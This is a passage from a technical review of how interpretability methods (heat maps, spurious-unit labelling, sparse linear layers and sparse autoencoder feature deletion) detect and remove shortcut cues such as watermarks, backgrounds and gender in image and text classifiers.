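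Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify this kind of faulty reasoning. The evidence supports them for visible cues that reverse a diagnosis, but it is less informative about false alarms. They expect a good method to score 0 for a network trained without the cue, but they keep only images in which the cue reverses that network's answer. In those images the cue does affect the model, as the patches did with the retrained skin-cancer classifier, so a map that marks the cue is correct.

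### Important or merely conspicuous

A heat map might mark tags and stripes only because they stand out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

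Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 either way.

The researchers then made heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation. They compared the average importance of the watermarked area with that of the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever network they examined. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while which of the two versions the network came from explained only 2 to 3%. An edge detector produced similar results.

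The heat maps gave the watermark even more importance for networks trained without watermarks. This was partly justified, because adding watermarks to half the test images lowered these networks' AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. The networks trained on the second version are the better test, since watermarks had little effect on performance but the maps still highlighted them. However, these networks may have used the watermark's pixels to work out what was underneath, and Clark and colleagues point out that a heat map cannot distinguish this from a shortcut.

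The numbers used to store colours also affected the results. When the researchers represented black by 1 and white by 0, the networks classified equally well, but three of the five methods tended to give the bright watermark less importance than the same area in images without it. The formula for integrated gradients suggests a reason. It multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel stored as a number close to the baseline gets little credit however much the network uses it.

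A second experiment used lightness as the cue, so the shortcut had no specific location in the image. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded to both darkened and brightened images only in networks that had learned the shortcut, as a good method should.

Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with each method's default settings, so the methods may do better with other networks or settings. Their results cast doubt on what a highlighted tag proves, but they don't overturn the finding from the horse photographs. There, the tag stood out in the older classifier's maps but not in the neural network's, and editing the tag confirmed the difference.

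Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added a cue only after training, so the model could not have learned it. In one test, the cue was a bright pixel in the corner of images with a particular label. Several methods shifted their attributions towards the pixel, which Tan and colleagues count as an error. But a model can react to a cue it never saw in training. One of the methods, occlusion, scores each part of an image by how much the model's output changes when that part is hidden. If occlusion marks the pixel, the pixel affected the output, so its attribution is correct for that image even though the model never learned a shortcut.

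### Comparing several models or inputs

Some recent methods look for unusual behaviour across many inputs or models, which may work better for unknown cues than inspecting one map at a time. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that combine an image with text. In one medical collection, text normally received 71.7% of the attribution, but planting a hospital marker in the image raised the image's share to 77.7%. The method compares each input with a reference set. It flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. A harder test would show the marker to a model that ignores it, because the heat maps of tagged dogs failed in that case.

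*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether a tool detects that a model has stopped using the proper concepts. As the planted shortcut became more common in training, the model relied less on those concepts and so did the explanations, with a correlation of 0.85 on one collection and 0.82 on another. None of three versions of a rival method tracked the change reliably on both. The tool could therefore warn of a shortcut that nobody has named. However, the test used models trained with four different amounts of the shortcut, and a user with one model would have only a single value to interpret.

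*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influential training images with heat maps. The researchers planted a patch in pictures of dogs, then pasted it onto ships. For each patched ship, the method finds the training images that most harmed the classifier's answer and marks the part of each that contributed to the error. When more of the training dogs had patches, more of the marked area fell on the patch. The marked images show where the mistake came from, but the user still needs a test image that contains the cue.

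To detect shortcuts that people cannot see, Achara and colleagues divide the images into blocks, rank the blocks by their importance to each of three models, and use statistical tests to compare the rankings across a whole collection, so nobody has to recognise the cue in a picture. *RoentMod* (2025) generates altered versions of a chest X-ray so that researchers can test how a classifier responds to the change. Experts then don't have to review large sets of heat maps by hand.

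## Reading and removing internal features

In the tests with planted tags, TCAV exposed the shortcut only when someone had chosen the tag as a concept to test. Other tools start with the network's internal units or features. Researchers find those that contribute most to a class, ask people what each one responds to, and then test the suspicious ones by altering the picture or deleting the feature.

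### Labelling the units of a robust network

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this for 232 ImageNet classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (a "robust" network), because people can recognise what its units respond to more easily. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units. To avoid showing people all of them, the researchers calculated

importance of unit j for class i = average activation of j × weight from j to i

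A unit's importance for class i is its average contribution to the class score over the training images that the network assigns to that class. Keeping the five most important units for each class gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

Five online workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. The altered copies sometimes clarified an ambiguous heat map. In one case, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration showed that the unit responded to the wires. The researchers labelled a unit core if most workers said it responded to the main object, and spurious if most chose the background or a separate object.

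Based on the workers' answers, 160 of the 1,160 pairs were classified as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

Each label depended on only five images, so the researchers then took the 65 images in the class that most activated each spurious unit and asked workers to compare the top five of these with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the heat maps focused on the same thing. But 65 images are only about 5% of a class, and the units may behave differently on the rest.

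To test whether a classifier relies on the features that the units respond to, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the units highlighted and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. It normally recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

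Drakes are an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise over some spurious region did at least 20 points more harm than noise over some core region. This criterion is lenient because a class needs only one such pair of regions to meet it. The regions also differ in size, but the trends were similar when the researchers equalised the total amount of noise.

### Ranking photographs by their cues

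Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs were spurious, spread over 357 classes. To measure reliance without editing any pictures, they scored each photograph by how strongly it activated the spurious units for its class, then compared accuracy on the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring test photographs. All 89 networks they tested were less accurate when the cues were weak or absent, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points.

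Unedited photographs avoid the side effects of noise, but an otter on land may be hard to recognise for reasons other than the missing water. A difference in accuracy between two sets of photographs is therefore weaker evidence that a classifier relies on water than a drop in accuracy after editing the same photographs.

In 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the cue was strong. Their accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for photographs that prominently showed the body of a car, presumably because a car body is also evidence for the car classes. Whether a unit is core or spurious depends on the class. One that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

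### Can one network stand in for another?

The labelled units belong to a robust network, whereas most people want to audit an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little because networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. As evidence, they compared different networks' accuracy gaps class by class and found an average correlation of 0.69. The networks evidently had trouble with the same classes when the cues were missing, but this could also happen if the photographs without the cues were harder for other reasons.

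Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found a difference that matters here. They added noise to either the object or its background in photographs where people had outlined the object, and calculated

relative foreground sensitivity = [a − a(object)] / [2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)]

Here a is accuracy with noise in the background, a(object) is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest possible difference at that average. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the score is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A higher score means the network depends more on the object.

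Robust ResNets scored much lower than ordinary ones, so they depended relatively more on the background. A list of spurious units from a robust network may therefore include cues that an ordinary network hardly uses. Heat maps did not reveal this difference because they overlapped with the object about equally in all the networks.

The list of cues can also be incomplete. Robust networks rely less on fine detail than ordinary ones do, so a shortcut based on fine detail might have no corresponding unit in the robust network. Testing the ordinary network with noise can expose false alarms among the listed cues, but it cannot reveal missing ones. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues that have no particular location.

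### Leaving few enough features to read

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep most of the network they want to study and replace only its last layer. They fit the new layer with an elastic net, which minimises

prediction error + λ · [(1 − α) · ½ Σ β² + α · Σ |β|]

where the β are the layer's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α divides it between the two terms. The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier, instead of 2,048.

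The next table shows the accuracy when the layer can use only some of its features.

| Last layer | All features | Ten largest weights for each class | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

Without its ten leading features, the original network still classified 55% of the pictures correctly, so someone who inspected only those ten would miss much of what it can use. The sparse layer can do much less without its leading features, so they describe it better. When people saw five of the sparse layer's features for an unnamed class, they correctly picked which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer and 33% for guessing.

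The sparse network is a new classifier, so its cues may differ from the original network's. Workers identified a chain-link fence as a spurious cue for "ballplayer" and water as one for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these cues into other pictures, the sparse network's answer consistently changed to the expected class, but the original network's did so only sometimes. These edits also test cue preference rather than reliance.

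An example with text is more convincing. Developers had retrained a toxic-comment classifier because it treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues read the features in a sparse version of the retrained model and found that the model now treated such words as strong evidence against toxicity. When they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, the sparse version classified them as harmless 74.4% of the time, and the retrained model did so 62.2% of the time. This confirmed that the unexpected cue affected the model they wanted to audit.

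### The profession classifier that used gender

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = Σ f(i) · v(i) + b + ε

Each v(i) is a fixed direction in the layer's activity, f(i) is how strongly feature i is active, b is a constant and ε is the part of the activity that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training makes ε small while penalising the total of the f(i), so most of them are zero for any one input. To delete a feature, researchers set its f(i) to zero and run the rest of the original network on the result.

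Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to repair a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. It was built on a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The repair, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. A program uses gradients to estimate how much deleting each feature would change the classifier's error on the training data. It selected 67 features.
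2. The researchers read the passages that activate each feature most, and look at which words the language model finds more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote language associated with women.
3. They delete those features.
4. Optionally, they train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women), whether or not the answer was correct. A classifier that used only gender would score 100% in that column and 50% on profession.

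| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers chose the features without using balanced data. For comparison, they had a program delete the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. The researchers could not apply SHIFT to individual units because they found almost none interpretable. When a program used balanced data to select 55 units to delete, profession accuracy was only 75.5%.

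*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) successfully repeated the experiment on three other language models, using a faster way of selecting features. This method needed fewer features than SHIFT, and the classifiers' answers matched gender close to 50% of the time.

### Simpler ways to get the same result

Gender is an easy cue to remove from biographies because a few words reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, describes a classifier trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" removed. Without using an autoencoder, it predicted profession with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

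Deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance, whereas SHIFT lets a person discover it by reading the features. Some later uses of the experiment don't require that discovery. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version that selects features with a probe trained to predict the spurious label. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark of this kind to compare autoencoders. A good score shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession when gender is already known to be the spurious cue.

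*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. The autoencoder probes used the features that differed most between the two classes, while the ordinary probes used the language model's activity directly. The researchers chose the best probe using validation data, with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. Including them brought no consistent gain, even when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

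These probes do not test what a classifier uses, so the results do not directly challenge SHIFT. One of the researchers' examples is closer to the problem of finding shortcuts. An autoencoder feature distinguished human from ChatGPT writing with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts in the data more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation, so it could have revealed the same shortcut. The autoencoder does have the advantage of separating several cues that a single probe blends.

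A feature's label can also be too broad. One feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. It responded to the English phrase but did not activate on the French one.

Autoencoders also miss some information, and researchers can't label or delete a feature that the autoencoder has missed. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the leftover ε accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activity. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoder in the profession experiment with a specialised one, which found additional features and raised profession accuracy by 1.7%.

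### Backgrounds, hair and writing in pictures

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed success with visual shortcuts. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) deleted features from CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They selected the features that were more active on average in pictures with a cue than in pictures without it, so they had to know the cue beforehand.

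| Task | Features deleted | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | Accuracy in the worst group | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Man or woman | Blond hair | Accuracy in the worst group | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Objects with a misleading word on the picture | Writing | Accuracy on three collections | 66%, 63%, 54% | 72%, 67%, 79% |

The bird and face results come from the best layer for each task. When the researchers accepted losses of up to four points in the other groups, accuracy in the worst group rose to 36.6% for birds and 86.7% for faces. Deleting units instead of autoencoder features had little or no effect under the stricter rule.

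Deleting features worked best on writing and worst on backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds become mixed with other information as the picture passes through the network. CLIP may also have had trouble with these birds for reasons other than the background. Replacing the backgrounds in the pictures would show how much improvement was possible.

Two other studies support the method for visible objects and parts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced connected features in seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts and found the expected cue, such as graffiti, in each. Deleting those features reduced the model's dependence on the cues. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurred the parts of aircraft photographs where selected features were active, which weakened the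 classifier's evidence more than blurring random parts did. However, the paper concludes that a single feature does not necessarily decide an answer on its own.

None of these experiments uses images in which texture and shape indicate different classes. A direct test would be to delete the network's features for fur and skin, then show it the image of the cat with elephant skin again.

### One route or several

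If deleting a feature has no effect, that is poor evidence that the classifier doesn't use the cue. For example, if a classifier answers "nurse" whenever either of two gender features is active, deleting one changes nothing for biographies that activate both, even though the classifier relies on gender. Wang and Lu's replacements of background activity in late layers also supported this conclusion.

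Deleting features can also improve accuracy without fully removing the cue. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues deleted, ten came from the embedding layer, which turns each word into numbers before the model processes any context. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleting only those ten raised profession accuracy to 85.6%, and deleting only the other 45 raised it to 84%. Either deletion alone gave most of the benefit of deleting all 55, as one would expect if gender information enters through words such as "she" and later features pass it on. But accuracy in the worst-performing group was 72.3% after deleting the ten and only 58.5% after deleting the 45, so gender information could still reach the classifier when only the later features were deleted.

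The further training in step 4 is the best evidence that the full set of deletions removed more than one of the ways the classifier could use gender. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the classifier could have relearned to use it through any features that remained. Instead, its answers matched gender slightly less often after this training, 52.0% of the time compared with 54.0% before. With longer training or a larger model, the classifier might still learn to use gender in another way.

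A model can stop relying on a cue and still retain the information. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller deleted selected features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. This reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions, but it remained as good at recognising the demographics associated with names. If a probe can still recover gender after a deletion, that therefore does not show that the deletion failed.

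It is harder to trust the label on an individual feature. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of a vision model, changing only the random starting point. Li matched each feature with the one in another autoencoder that pointed in the most similar direction, deleted each separately, and compared the changes in the model's output:

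error = Σ |change from match − change from original|² / Σ |change from original|²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the original change. Across three settings with the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the agreement is not a coincidence. But in the setting where only 12% passed, deleting a feature's match usually did not reproduce the effect of deleting the feature itself.

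A feature labelled "background" may therefore partly reflect how one autoencoder happened to divide up the network's activity, although deleting that autoencoder's features still has the effect that researchers measure. The profession experiment is persuasive because the balanced biographies tested the whole set of deletions, regardless of whether the labels were accurate. Without balanced data, an auditor could delete the features, change "she" to "he" throughout the biographies, and count how many of the classifier's answers still change.
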